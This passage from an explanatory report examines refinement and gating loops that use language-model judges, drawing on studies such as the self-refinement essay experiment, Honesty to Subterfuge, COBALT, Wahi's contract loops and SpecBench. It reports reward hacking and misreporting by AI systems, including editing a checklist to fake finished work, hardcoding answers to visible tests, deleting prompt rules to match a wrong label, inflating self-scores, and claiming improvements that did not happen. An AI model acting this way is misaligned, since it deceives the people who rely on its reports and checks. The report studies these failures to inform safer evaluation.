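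Reflexion's programming results depended on the quality of the tests the model wrote. With GPT-4, Reflexion raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 80% to 91%. On a similar set, MBPP, accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Reflexion stops revising when the tests pass, so weak tests can make it stop early with a wrong program.

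Shinn and colleagues also tried the loop without tests on 50 difficult Rust programming problems. Accuracy was 60% for a single attempt, 68% for the full loop and 52% for the loop with the notes but no tests. Without tests, the model could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and made programs worse.

### Why the best-of-n bound does not apply

The earlier bounds on best-of-n, including the n-fold limit on how much more likely any one output can become, assume that every draft comes from the same distribution. A revised draft comes from a different one, because the prompt now contains a draft and a critique. After one revision, the probability of the output y is

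q(y) = Σ π(y₀ | x) · J(f | x, y₀) · π(y | x, y₀, f)

where the sum runs over all first drafts y₀ and critiques f, π is the generator and J is the judge. The last factor can be thousands of times larger than π(y | x), the chance of writing y from the task alone.

Suppose only 1% of the shop's first drafts include a way to undo the migration. The judge flags the omission every time, and the generator fixes it in 90% of revisions. After one revision, the share of plans with an undo step is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9, or about 90%. This shift of about 3.8 nats takes two drafts and one critique. Choosing the better of two independent drafts could raise the share to only about 2%, and best-of-n would need about 230 drafts to reach 90%.

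The same mechanism can make a rare exploit common. In the earlier best-of-n example, only one draft in 1,000 falsely claimed that an administrator had tested the plan, so a set of four drafts was unlikely to include that claim. In a refinement loop, the judge might write "no evidence that anyone has tested this plan". If the generator can't run a test, it can satisfy this complaint only by falsely claiming that a test took place.

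A revision loop may also exert very little optimization pressure. If the critique is vague or the generator returns its draft unchanged, the output changes little or not at all, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of that pressure.

Some of the change between drafts comes from the request to revise, not from the judge's feedback. Madaan and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing specific feedback with generic feedback or none. When asked to make programs faster, ChatGPT scored 27.5% with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none. Feedback mattered far more when ChatGPT rewrote a text to reverse its sentiment, with scores of 43.2%, 31.2% and 0% respectively.

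There is also some direct evidence that revision can produce a better output than any of a few independent samples. When people compared ChatGPT's refined output with four of its unrefined ones, they preferred the refined output to all four.

### The essay experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, July 2024) tested whether a judge's scores remain accurate when a model repeatedly revises a draft using the judge's feedback. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model acted as both judge and author, under different prompts. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. The loop ran for five rounds, so each run gave six versions of the essay,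 including the original.

Pan and colleagues independently varied whether the judge and the author received one or three previous rounds of the dialogue, which gave four settings. They ran 23 essays in each setting with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 92 series per model.

Human raters scored the essays with the same rubric. All 23 raters were native English speakers with a background in the humanities and had passed a trial round. Three of them scored each essay, and no rater saw two essays from the same series. Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the judge score each essay without the dialogue. This "offline" judge did not influence the revisions.

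With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but on the other parts of the rubric, human scores leveled off after the first revision or declined in later ones.

GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by a smaller margin. The human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds and were rising again by the end. The last round with GPT-3.5 fits the definition of overoptimization, but GPT-4's loop showed some evaluator exploitation without clearly reaching that point.

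One of the published GPT-3.5 series shows that a score can change after only minor revisions. The judge gave the original essay a 5 for detail and asked for more vivid description. The author mostly paraphrased the essay, and the detail score rose to 8. The judge then asked for "deeper reflection on the broader implications", and the author polished the opening and added two general sentences about trust and inspiring others. The depth score rose from 7 to 9. The next draft was nearly identical, yet the judge lowered its depth score to 8 and its detail score from 9 to 7.

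### What the shared history changes

The offline judge used the same model and rubric as the judge in the dialogue, but its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore depended on the dialogue rather than on a general tendency to overrate this kind of essay.

The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also depended on whether the judge and the author saw the same number of previous rounds of dialogue. When they did, the judge's scores rose clearly above the human scores, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. The total amount of context cannot explain this difference, because the unequal settings contained more context than the setting in which both roles saw one round.

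Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and author come to misread the rubric in the same way because they are copies of one model. This explanation is incomplete, since the offline judge is also a copy and did not share the misreading. Alternatively, the judge may give higher scores when the author follows its advice. But a judge that saw three rounds while the author saw one could also see whether its advice was followed, and in that setting the gap was not significant. Neither explanation fits all four settings well. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a modest gap could have gone undetected.

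The experiment shows that revision differs from selection in that the judge's standard can change along with the drafts when the loop has a shared history. In best-of-n, the judge usually scores every draft under the same prompt, so only the drafts can change. The last essay in a revision loop may score higher than the first partly because the judge has become more lenient. A developer can check for this with little compute by having a new copy of the judge score the first and last drafts without the dialogue.

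### Ten rounds of self-scoring

A judge that does not see the dialogue can still be unsafe in some loops. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a loop in which the model saw only the latest draft and feedback, and accepted a revision only if its own score for the text improved. They ran the loop for up to ten rounds on six models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Gemini. The main task was translation into English from four languages with relatively little training data, such as Yoruba.

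Xu and colleagues measured self-bias, the average amount by which a model overrates its own output:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true quality)

This is the negative of the proxy gap, averaged over n examples. Scores ranged from −25 for a very poor translation to 0 for a perfect one. An automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference served as a substitute for human ratings.

Bias grew in all six models. GPT-4 and Gemini scored their own translations higher and higher, while the metric showed no improvement. In one example, the correct translation describes mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored this at −11. After two revisions, the wording was smoother but the meaning was still wrong. The human still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

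The results of a small human check were consistent with the metric. One graduate student rated 50 translations by each of three models before and after ten rounds of revision and found no measurable improvement. By these ratings, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6.

The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure. When the task was to include a list of given words, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that used all of them rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, but its own estimate of its progress rose much faster.

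The acceptance rule probably contributed to the bias, because keeping only the revisions with higher scores favors overrated ones, as best-of-n does. Xu and colleagues measured this effect without revision by having models choose the best of several of their own translations. LLaMA2 7B's bias rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. So even if a fresh judge is reasonably accurate when its scores aren't used for selection, as in the essay experiment, its scores for the drafts it selects can still be inflated.

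### Omitted goals and forbidden shortcuts

Papers on these loops use "in-context reward hacking" for several effects. In the essay experiment, the judge and the human raters applied the same rubric, and the term referred to the gap between their scores. This usage fits a model exploiting its evaluator through feedback in the context window.

Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues had used the term differently earlier in 2024, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. As Pan and colleagues describe that work, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, with simulated people supplying the reactions. Both engagement and toxicity rose. The paper's definition concerns harmful side effects on something the objective leaves out, in this case toxicity, and the engagement score itself may have been accurate.

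In the shop's case, a judge that scores only speed could correctly rate each new plan as faster than the last, even if each one dropped another safety check. A more accurate judge of speed would not prevent this, because the developer did not ask the judge to score safety.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied a third effect, in which feedback leads a model to take a forbidden shortcut. After each attempt, the program showed the model its reward, which came from the task environment rather than a prompted judge. If the reward was too low, the program also asked the model to reflect on how to do better. In one task, the model had a checklist of research work, some of it unfinished, and could get a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the work appear complete.

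GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of the runs with repeated feedback. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Even if the true rate per attempt were 0.03%, about the highest rate consistent with no edits in 10,000 attempts, ten separate attempts would produce an edit only 0.3% of the time. GPT-4o edited the checklist in 0.2% of single attempts, and the two o1 models from 2024 were also close to zero. With reflection, the rate for the most susceptible of these models reached 97%. In this case, feedback made a very rare output common, which best-of-n with a few drafts could not do.

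The percentages cannot serve as estimates for ordinary work, because the tasks offered no honest way to earn a high reward. In runs without training, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini tampered with the code that calculated the reward.

### Wrong tests and newer models

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The models solved programming problems with deliberately wrong feedback. The experiment swapped the expected answers of two of a problem's public tests, so that no correct program could pass either, and left the other public tests correct. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and revised the program, up to eight times. A hidden set of correct tests measured the program's true quality.

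All six models ended with fewer correct programs than they had at the start. Most had their largest drop at the first revision, when they changed working programs to satisfy wrong tests. GPT-5's accuracy then went up and down, because it often reversed a harmful change when the next test was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy kept falling, although it had risen steadily when all the tests were correct.

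Most of the models rarely cheated outright, such as by writing the expected answer into the program. The most common fault was reinterpreting the problem to fit the wrong test and then solving a different problem. GPT-5 sorted the faults into categories, and its labels agreed with the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples. Calling this reinterpretation reward hacking seems a little harsh, because a human programmer who trusts a failing test might also conclude that they had misread the task.

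The feedback in this experiment came from a programmatic check, but a prompted judge's critique can be wrong in a similar way. Models may find a critique easier to dispute, since they have reason to treat a failed test as a fact. We therefore can't infer from these results how often these models would follow a judge's bad advice.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a 2026 model, convert pictures of tables into HTML. In each of seven rounds, Kim prompted the model to judge its HTML against the picture, list the errors and revise. A program scored each version's similarity to a reference on a scale from 0 to 1.

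On 476 tables from financial reports, the revision loop lowered average similarity from 0.792 to 0.772, making 42% of the tables worse and 24% better. On 272 tables from a broader range of documents, gains and losses nearly canceled out. In both sets, the loop produced a better version than the first draft for some tables. But for the financial tables, choosing the version that the judge scored highest still gave worse results on average than keeping the first draft.

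In a typical failure, the first draft put a section label in an ordinary cell, as the reference did. The judge marked this as an error, and the generator turned the label into a header spanning the table. Part of the measured loss therefore reflects a difference in formatting conventions, and nobody checked which version readers would find more useful.

Kim then ran the loop without the judge's list of errors, telling the generator only to improve its previous output. On the 99 financial tables that went through both loops, the average loss was the same. Asking the generator to improve a good draft was apparently enough to damage it, so a fall in quality during revision is not always evaluator exploitation. The essay experiment had no comparable run without feedback, so repeated rewriting may also account for some of the decline in its human scores.

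The average loss Kim found was not stable, and was close to zero in later runs from the same starting point. The finding on severe losses, which Kim defined as drops in similarity of more than 0.10, is more reliable. In a loop without the judge's feedback, severe losses affected 3.6% of the financial tables. An instruction to preserve the table's structure unless the picture clearly called for a change reduced this to 0.8%. The instruction did not raise average quality, and in a smaller test it prevented severe losses less reliably when the judge's feedback was also present.

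Kim's judge received only the latest version of the draft, so this experiment does not test whether newer models still inflate their scores when the judge and author share a history.

### An engineer's account from Anthropic

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described several months of work on a loop in which agents designed web pages and built applications. When the agents evaluated their own work, they praised it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. The engineer therefore gave the judging to a separate agent. This judge was also lenient at first, but making it skeptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

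The judge scored web designs on originality, overall coherence, technical execution and usability. It opened the page in a browser and clicked through it before writing a critique. The generator then either refined its design or started a different one. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours. Scores generally rose and then leveled off. Later designs tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the final one.

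Evaluator exploitation could explain that preference, but so could chance. If ten designs were equally good and a person's taste varied a little from one to the next, the last would be the favorite only one time in ten. Even if the designs improved steadily on average, a middle version would sometimes be the favorite. To show exploitation, the engineer would have had to compare blind ratings with the judge's scores over many runs.

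The criteria also affected the designs directly, because the generator received the same criteria as the judge. Its first drafts were already better than those it wrote without the criteria, so some of the improvement must have come from adding them to the prompt and not from the feedback. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria pushed the pages toward a similar look.

In the application tests, the engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced one in which the game did not respond to the player's input. The full system, which had a planner and a judge as well as the generator, produced a playable game with some faults, but it cost more than 20 times as much. With only one pair of runs, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the judge, the planner, or the extra spending, which might have helped any method.

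One engineer's account shows how a judge can fail. In early runs, the judge found real bugs, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read the judge's logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with, and rewrote its prompt over several rounds. This should bring the judge closer to the engineer's standards, so their later agreement is not independent evidence of quality. The account comes from the company that sells the model and doesn't count successes and failures, so it can establish that these failures happen but not how often.

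### When revision improves true quality

Feedback from an outside check gives the clearest gains. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four models spent four hours improving programs for difficult optimization problems, with a public evaluation after every attempt. Their average performance rose by more than 400 points, and the best model, o4-mini-high, reached a rating in the top 12% of human competitors. The evaluations showed how well each program worked, which the model did not know when it wrote the program.

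In *COBALT*, repeated revision did harm when the tests used for feedback were wrong but helped when they were correct. In a separate evaluation, an 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues had trained to revise code solved about 27% of the problems at the first attempt and 38.5% after eight revisions.

Xu and colleagues found much the same in translation. They replaced the model's own feedback with that of a trained evaluator that could see a reference translation. The evaluator reported the location and severity of each error but did not supply corrections. Quality now improved from round to round, and GPT-4 repaired most of the sentence about the diabetic mice. It had been able to correct the error but had not detected it. This evaluator would be of little practical use in a scaffold, because a scaffold that already had a reference translation would not need to produce one.

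A prompted judge can provide some of this information when it can observe more than the generator's text. Anthropic's judge found broken buttons by clicking on them. The shop's judge could run a plan on a copy of the database and report that 200 records were missing. That report would give the generator an actual problem to fix, one it could not have found from the plan alone.

A judge with no new information can still catch faults that are easy to see on inspection, such as the missing words in Self-Refine. It can also limit the damage from aimless rewriting. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept revising its answers without a judge made them longer, and the ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Results were better when a judge compared successive versions, though such a judge also decides which changes to keep.

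The quality of the first draft also matters. Kim ran the table loop on 100 tables with five other generators and the same judge. The generator with poor first drafts and much room for improvement gained about 0.09, while one with good first drafts lost about 0.06. Across all six generators, the loop tended to help more when the best of the eight versions was much better than the first. Six generators are too few to establish a rule, but Anthropic's engineer noticed something similar. The judge caught important faults in applications built by Claude Opus 4.5, but was often unnecessary with the stronger Opus 4.6, except on tasks near the limit of what the model could do.

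A developer cannot tell from the judge's scores how much room a generator has to improve. In Kim's experiment, only the reference tables showed which generators could improve, and a scaffold in use has no such references. The developer can still use an outside check to compare first and final drafts on a sample of tasks before deciding how many rounds of revision to run, if any.

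## Loops in which the judge decides what is kept

A judge can decide which changes to a program, a web page or a stored prompt are kept. Each cycle starts from the kept version, so the judge's mistakes can accumulate.

### How wrong verdicts add up

Suppose the shop's agent maintains a migration script and proposes one change to it per cycle. A share g of the proposals are improvements and the rest do harm. The judge accepts an improvement with probability a and a harmful change with probability b. After T cycles, the expected number of harmful changes in the script is

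T · (1 − g) · b

If g = 0.7 and b = 0.2, each cycle has a 6% chance of adding a harmful change. After 50 cycles the script contains three harmful changes on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. Fifty separate choices among plans with the same error rate would also produce three bad results on average, but each would affect only one job, while a harmful change in the script affects every later job.

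The loop still makes progress if the accepted improvements outweigh the accepted damage. When both kinds of change are equally large, this requires

g · a > (1 − g) · b

A judge that accepts 60% of improvements and 40% of harmful changes breaks even when 40% of proposals are improvements (g = 0.4). While the script still has obvious faults, most proposals may be improvements. Once the agent has fixed those faults, g may drop below 0.4, and the same judge then makes the script worse on average.

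If the gate accepts a share w of the proposals, each kept change adds at most ln(1/w) nats of optimization pressure, the same bound as when a scaffold keeps drafting until a plan passes. A gate that accepts half of the proposals adds up to 0.69 nats per kept change, or 6.9 nats over ten. A gate that accepts everything adds none, although the script can still deteriorate as unfiltered changes accumulate.

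### An experiment with a sign-up page

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared three gates for an agent meant to get more visitors to sign up for a web service. The agent could edit the landing page, the text and the sign-up steps. A simulation of visitors then computed the number of sign-ups from four properties: whether the page had a clear sign-up button, how much data it loaded, how many steps sign-up took and how long the text was. The agent had no network or file access to the simulation.

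The first gate was self-approval, under which a change passed if the agent had edited the files and given a reason. The second gate was a prompted judge, a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the latest edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt included an instruction to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The third gate was an outside check that accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each gate had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles across the three gates.

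The agent claimed an improvement in every one of the 54 cycles. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell. The starting page had produced 33.3 sign-ups on average, and the runs ended as follows:

| Gate | Accepted changes with no gain | Improvements rejected | Sign-ups at best | Sign-ups at end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-approval | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Prompted judge | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
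| Outside check | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The outside check's zero losses follow from its rule, so only the losses under the other two gates are findings. Under self-approval, the agent lost 19% of the best result it had reached. In one of these runs, sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104 as the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button. The agent then added customer testimonials and another input field, and sign-ups fell to 98, 97 and 91. This is the pattern to expect when the obvious faults have been fixed and the gate keeps accepting changes.

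The judge's percentages come from very few cases. They imply that it accepted nine changes, four of which reduced sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight that increased them. One of those three removed the email verification step, and it counted as an improvement because the simulation measured only sign-ups. The judge's stated reason for rejecting it was that it would only inflate the number of unverified sign-ups, and a person running the service might well agree.

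Park and Choi also tested whether the judge lacked ability or information. In a control task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The same judge accepted no useless changes and rejected no useful ones. Self-approval still failed, and half of the changes accepted that way achieved nothing.

So the judge could assess a page well when the page contained the answer. On the sign-up task, it could measure the page's size and the length of the text, but it could not determine how strongly visitors would react to either. Park and Choi chose the strength of those reactions themselves, so the error rates would be different with real visitors. But they cite reports from companies' online experiments that around two-thirds of ideas that experts consider plausible have no benefit or do harm, which suggests that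 the problem isn't limited to the simulation.

The outside check may have had an unfair advantage because it gave the agent the number of sign-ups each change had gained or lost. When Park and Choi withheld these numbers and returned only the verdict, the final result was 110.0 instead of 113.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from keeping the right changes.

These are mistaken acceptances, not active exploitation, in which the search moves toward whatever the judge overrates. The agent proposed changes that brought no gain at the same rate, 56%, under all three gates, so there is no sign that it was learning to get past the judge, though six cycles may be too few for that to happen. Park and Choi call the study a preliminary pilot. It used one agent model and one judge model, both unnamed, with three runs per condition. It is decent evidence that a careful judge can fail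 in this way, but the percentages could easily change in a larger study.

A consumer web service motivated the pilot. Its agent ran for about six weeks and approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and traffic stayed flat or at zero.

### When the loop rewrites a stored prompt

Many scaffolds use the same stored prompt for every job, so a change to that prompt that passes the gate affects every later job. In the earlier example, one draft in 1,000 falsely claimed that an administrator had tested the plan, and best-of-four returned such a plan 0.4% of the time. Suppose that one proposed prompt edit in 1,000 tells the generator to include this claim, and that the judge always accepts the edit. After 100 cycles, there is a 9.5% chance that the instruction is in the prompt. If it is, nearly every later plan contains the false claim. One wrong verdict can therefore raise the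 share of drafts with the claim from 0.1% to nearly all, a shift of about ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production, mainly for reviewing contracts. One model rewrote the prompt of a contract-reviewing agent, a prompted judge scored the agent's answers, and the loop kept the rewrites that scored well. Part of the score depended on whether the agent's explanation of a defect matched a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily, and the loop arrived at a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

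This is active exploitation. Nobody had told the optimizing model about the judge's preference, and the search found it because copying the vocabulary was easier than finding defects. The size of the jump is less certain than the mechanism. The two percentages could describe the same cases only if there were at least 65, but the test sets with scored explanations had at most 19, so the before and after figures probably cover different cases.

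Another loop rewrote the instructions of the judge itself, which rated code quality on a five-point scale. Its ratings matched the reference ratings 80% of the time on the small set used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code directories. If the full set includes the tuning cases, agreement on the remaining directories was 41% or 45%, depending on which of the two tuning-set sizes Wahi gives is correct. Overfitting probably explains much of this drop, but some of the disagreement may be between two models, because senior engineers supplied the reference ratings for only 15 directories. A second model, tuned to imitate the engineers, supplied the other 39.

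Four rewrites of the scoring criteria did no better than the original instructions. The best version made the judge write its reasons before its score, and it matched three more directories than the original did. Wahi considers this the campaign's one reliable gain, but three out of 54 is a small difference, especially for the best of six versions.

The optimizer could sometimes improve its measured results without getting higher scores from the judge. In an early prototype, it replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the program that read them silently filled in a 3 for each one. These 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the broken prompt. In another case, a data-processing error had labeled a contract compliant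 even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to make its answer match the wrong label.

### Wahi's safeguards and what got past them

Wahi's remedy takes the final decision away from the judge. A language model still reviews each proposed edit, but a program can reject the edit even if the reviewer approves it. The program limits the number of changes, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still produces the expected format. If both the reviewer and the program accept an edit, the loop runs the test cases again and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen. Wahi also withholds some of the test cases from the models that write and review edits.

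Wahi also plants canaries, test cases whose reference answer no honest analysis could produce. A perfect score then indicates that the agent has found the reference answers. The idea came from an accident in which an agent with access to stored results scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including one whose reference answer was a mistake. Without that access, it scored 68.1%.

The safeguards intervened 13 times over roughly 50 iterations. In six of those cases, the program and the reviewing model had both approved an edit that made the agent worse, and only the new test run caught it. One of these edits cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewing model can miss even a loss this large because it reads the edit without seeing its effects.

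The count of 13 is somewhat too high. Two of the rejections occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples per edit than the program did. It also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

The vocabulary trick could probably still go undetected. If the same judge scores the tests when they are rerun, the preamble raises the pass rate and the loop keeps the preamble. A preamble that raises the judge's scores on familiar cases should also raise them on new ones, so Wahi's suggestion that the held-out cases would reveal gross examples seems doubtful. Most of the held-out sets also contained only four to eight cases, too few to show anything but a dramatic decline. A comparison with human labels for the defects would expose the trick.

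The review step has another weak point. When the reviewing model rejects an edit, the optimizer gets its objections and may try again, up to three times. Because the optimizer is responding to those objections, an edit that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only suit the reviewer better.

### Gates that use a program's score

Flattering wording doesn't affect a program that runs tests, but the program can check only what its author thought to include. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study for an ICLR 2026 workshop, measured how much this limit matters when an agent improves code for up to 100 steps. The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5. In 43 tasks, they tried to speed up routines that run on graphics processors. The agents could see a score for the speed of the routine alone, while a hidden measure tracked the speed of training a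 whole model that used it.

In 73.8% of these runs, the visible score improved and the hidden measure did not. For some optimization problems from ALE-Bench, where the hidden measure was a larger set of test inputs, the figure was 46.8%. In the graphics tasks, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

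The study counts all such runs as reward hacking, which is too broad to separate exploitation from disappointment. If a routine takes up 1% of training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by about 0.5%, which ordinary measurement variation could hide. The results do show that a gate using the visible score would have kept a great many changes with no practical benefit, and that further steps did not correct this.

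The same team had the agent review its own history for signs of exploitation, but this was not a dependable substitute for a better test. With a review after every new best score, the exploitation rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% in the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the ALE-Bench problems.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, contains the clearest example of a gate discarding good work. An agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. At one point it had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

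Such deliberate exploits were rare among the 30 software projects in the study. Much more often, features passed their separate tests but did not work together. In one database, the agent had written separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and a query that combined the two failed. Adding visible tests for combinations reduced the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task. On the harder compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent couldn't satisfy all the extra tests properly.

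Selection by a numerical grade doesn't always encourage exploitation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a series of agents, each a rewritten version of an earlier one and chosen by its grade. The later agents hacked the reward less often on 38 graphics-processor cases that were not used in the selection. The experiment does not show which rewrites were responsible.

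### Correcting for the number of attempts

Even fair scores vary from run to run. If a loop keeps any change that beats the best score so far, then with enough attempts it will keep one that was merely lucky.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, calculate how large this effect can be. If each candidate's score contains random error of typical size s, and the loop keeps the best of K candidates, the winner's score is too high by at most

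s · √(2 ln K)

on average. In their experiment, a language model rewrote the scaffold of a travel-planning agent, and a program scored the plans from 0 to 1. The typical error of one test run was 0.023. Choosing among 10 to 30 candidates on the basis of one run each could therefore overstate the best score by 0.05 to 0.06. Averaging four runs per candidate halves this. After accepting a change, the loop also measured the new version again, so that the next candidate would not have to beat a lucky score.

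With these precautions, the loop raised the score of an agent using a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.16 to 0.30 on 72 tasks not used in the selection. Gates can produce real progress when they rely on repeated measurements of something close to the goal.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, makes the gate stricter as the number of attempts grows. Language models propose strategies for trading shares, and a program tests each strategy on past prices. Its score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the returns vary. To pass, a strategy must beat the best score so far and also exceed

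bar = √V · K(N)

V is the variance of all the scores so far and N is their number. K(N) approximates the highest of N standard normal draws, the same quantity that determined the gain from best-of-n. The bar therefore estimates the best score that luck alone would produce. With V = 0.12, it rises from 0.55 after 10 attempts to 0.88 after 100.

Of 37 searches with this gate, 36 reported finding nothing worth certifying. All 16 searches without it reported a strategy. On later price data, no strategy from either group, including the one that passed the gate, had a return statistically distinguishable from zero. The searches used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Since the experiment contained no strategy known to work, it can't show how often the gate would reject a good one.

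A search could also lower the bar. If it adds many mediocre candidates with nearly identical scores, V shrinks faster than K(N) grows. For one more candidate with an exactly average score, the relative change in the bar is about

−(1 / 2N) · (1 − 1 / ln N)

Adding 30 such candidates to an existing 30 lowers the bar by about 21%. An earlier candidate's record then looks more impressive, although the candidate has not changed. Gençay proposes setting a minimum for V or never letting the bar fall. When a script inserted 30 near-copies into recorded searches, the bar fell by a median of 0.18 without either safeguard and by 0.05 with a minimum for V.

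There is little evidence that the models themselves used this trick. When GPT-4.1 could see the unprotected bar, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates, compared with 65% when it could not. Each condition had three searches, so the difference could be due to chance.

Gençay's correction accounts only for luck, so it would not stop the exploitation that Wahi observed. The bar is based on the assumption that undeserved scores vary at random. An agent that has learned which terms raise the judge's scores gets a high score every time, so repeating the measurement will not reveal the problem.

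### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist applies the same principle to a population of hypotheses. It compares them in pairs and builds on the winners, so a wrong verdict can influence later hypotheses, as in a gate. A single mistake does less damage, though, because a good hypothesis that loses one comparison stays in the pool and can win others.

More comparisons don't remove a preference that the judge brings to all of them. In the Elo system, the expected share of wins for hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

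1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means that the judge should prefer A about 76% of the time. If the judge likes confident writing, the tournament measures that liking very precisely. For the same reason, a rising top rating shows that newer hypotheses beat older ones in the judge's opinion, which may or may not mean that the science has improved.

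In 2025, Google's researchers compared the ratings with known answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is useful evidence, but part of the correlation may only reflect that some questions are easier than others. New hypotheses also lack the established answers that exam questions have. Laboratory tests have supported some of the system's proposals, but researchers would also have to test hypotheses that lost the tournament to find out whether it had picked the right ones.

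## Whether a prompted judge functions as a reward

Researchers often call a judge's score a reward. RAP's search uses a language model's rating of each step as a reward, and Pan and colleagues described their inflated essay scores as reward hacking. The term raises a worry from reinforcement learning that a system will come to care about its reward more than about the task. It isn't obvious that this worry applies to a program that drafts four migration plans and runs the one with the highest score.

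### Three senses of the word

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a training signal that a program uses to calculate how to change a model's weights. In planning, a reward is an objective, the quantity a program compares when choosing among options. In everyday speech, a reward is something an agent wants and will act to get, and "goal" is a clearer word for that.

The judge's score of 9 for plan 3 is an objective, because the loop compares it with the other scores and then executes plan 3. No weights change, so the score isn't a training signal, although a developer could later train the generator on the winning plans. The score also isn't obviously anyone's goal, since the loop is a few lines of code and the generator never receives the score.

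The standard theory makes it easy to merge these senses because, as de Font Reaulx notes in slides from 2026, its reward both teaches the agent and is the agent's target. De Font Reaulx proposes treating reward signals as observations from which the agent learns what is valuable. The agent can then also revise its view by reasoning. For example, a person who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

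In a refinement loop, a critique such as "no way to undo the migration if it fails" may serve the generator as evidence about what a good plan needs, or only as an obstacle to a score of 9. Both would usually lead to the same revision, but the revisions would differ when the generator cannot fix the fault honestly.

### Why a training signal need not become a goal

A simple form of reinforcement learning changes the weights after each output by

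Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the weights, η is a small step size, r is the reward for output y, and b is the average reward. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes y more likely. If plans average 7, a plan that scores 9 has r − b = +2 and becomes more likely, while a plan that scores 5 has r − b = −2 and becomes less likely. The reward determines only the size and sign of the change and is not an input to π, the model that writes the next plan.

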